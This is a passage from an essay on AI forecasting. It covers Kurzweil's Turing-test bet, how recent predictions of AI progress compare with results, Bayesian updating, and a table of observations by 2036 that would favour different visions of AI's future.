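The bet's clear rules have already settled one dispute. In June 2014 the organisers of an easier contest declared that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil had an incentive to agree, but he said he hadn't won the bet, as Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014) reported. As of late 2026, the bet has about three years left. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put his chance of winning at 85 per cent in September 2025.

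If Kurzweil wins, he will have made an impressive forecast 27 years ahead. But his win would be weak evidence for the singularity he expects in 2045, because a machine can imitate human conversation without being able to improve itself.

### How accurate such forecasts have been

Recent forecasts of AI have mostly been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with about 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030, but it reached 94 per cent by September 2026.

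The largest error was also in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians haven't yet formally validated the proof. Todd also estimates that real progress is 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, somewhat faster than its writers found when they graded their predictions for 2025.

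The forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but they were right that it would have no large effect on national output or employment by now.

Simply moving every forecast closer would be the wrong way to correct for these errors. A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she could, she would already have made it. The AI Impacts date has moved closer in three successive surveys, which suggests that earlier respondents gave too little weight to rapid progress. But three revisions are few, and each survey used a different sample.

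Forecasts over several decades have a worse record, as far as anyone can score them, since most give no probability and many give no date. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Von Foerster's population curve held for more than thirty years and then failed, so its early success didn't show that the forecast was sound. Few people predicted today's AI even five years ago, according to a Stanford report summarised in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026). A probability for 2100 is useful because it shows what somebody believes, but nobody has shown that such numbers are accurate.

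### What to watch for by 2036

New evidence helps to choose between two visions only if one makes it more likely than the other:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under one vision / chance under the other)

Suppose someone thinks an intelligence explosion is a quarter as likely as a slow spread of AI. She then sees something that has a 60 per cent chance of happening if there is an explosion and a 15 per cent chance if there isn't. Her odds for an explosion rise from 1:4 to even.

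Some evidence on whether AI will advance smoothly comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which found gradual improvement across many text-based work tasks and little sign of sudden jumps. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's attempts at these tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 per cent in mid-2024 to over 70 per cent in late 2025. If the trend continues, AI will do most text-based work tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030.

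Ten years is too short to test some visions. A global collapse before 2036 would not show that collapse will keep recurring, and ten peaceful years would provide almost no evidence about the next ten thousand.

| Observation by 2036 | Favours | Over |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's research keeps accelerating after it stops adding staff and chips | Intelligence explosion | Feedback that fades |
| Success on work tasks keeps rising smoothly, as Mertens and colleagues project | Gradual take-off | Sudden take-off |
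| World product grows by over 10 per cent in a year without a slump beforehand | Explosive growth | Ordinary growth and stagnation |
| AI can do nearly all office work, but world growth stays near 3 per cent | AI that spreads slowly | Explosive growth |
| A mouse emulation learns like a living mouse, and AI still can't do most office work | The Age of Em | Intelligence explosion |
| The leading AI company's advantage grows from two months to over a year | A singleton | Continued competition |
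| World fertility falls below 1.8, and AI adds little to research | Stagnation | Ordinary growth |
| Major powers agree on limits to AI, and the limits hold for years | The Long Now, with slow institutions restraining fast technology | Intelligence explosion |
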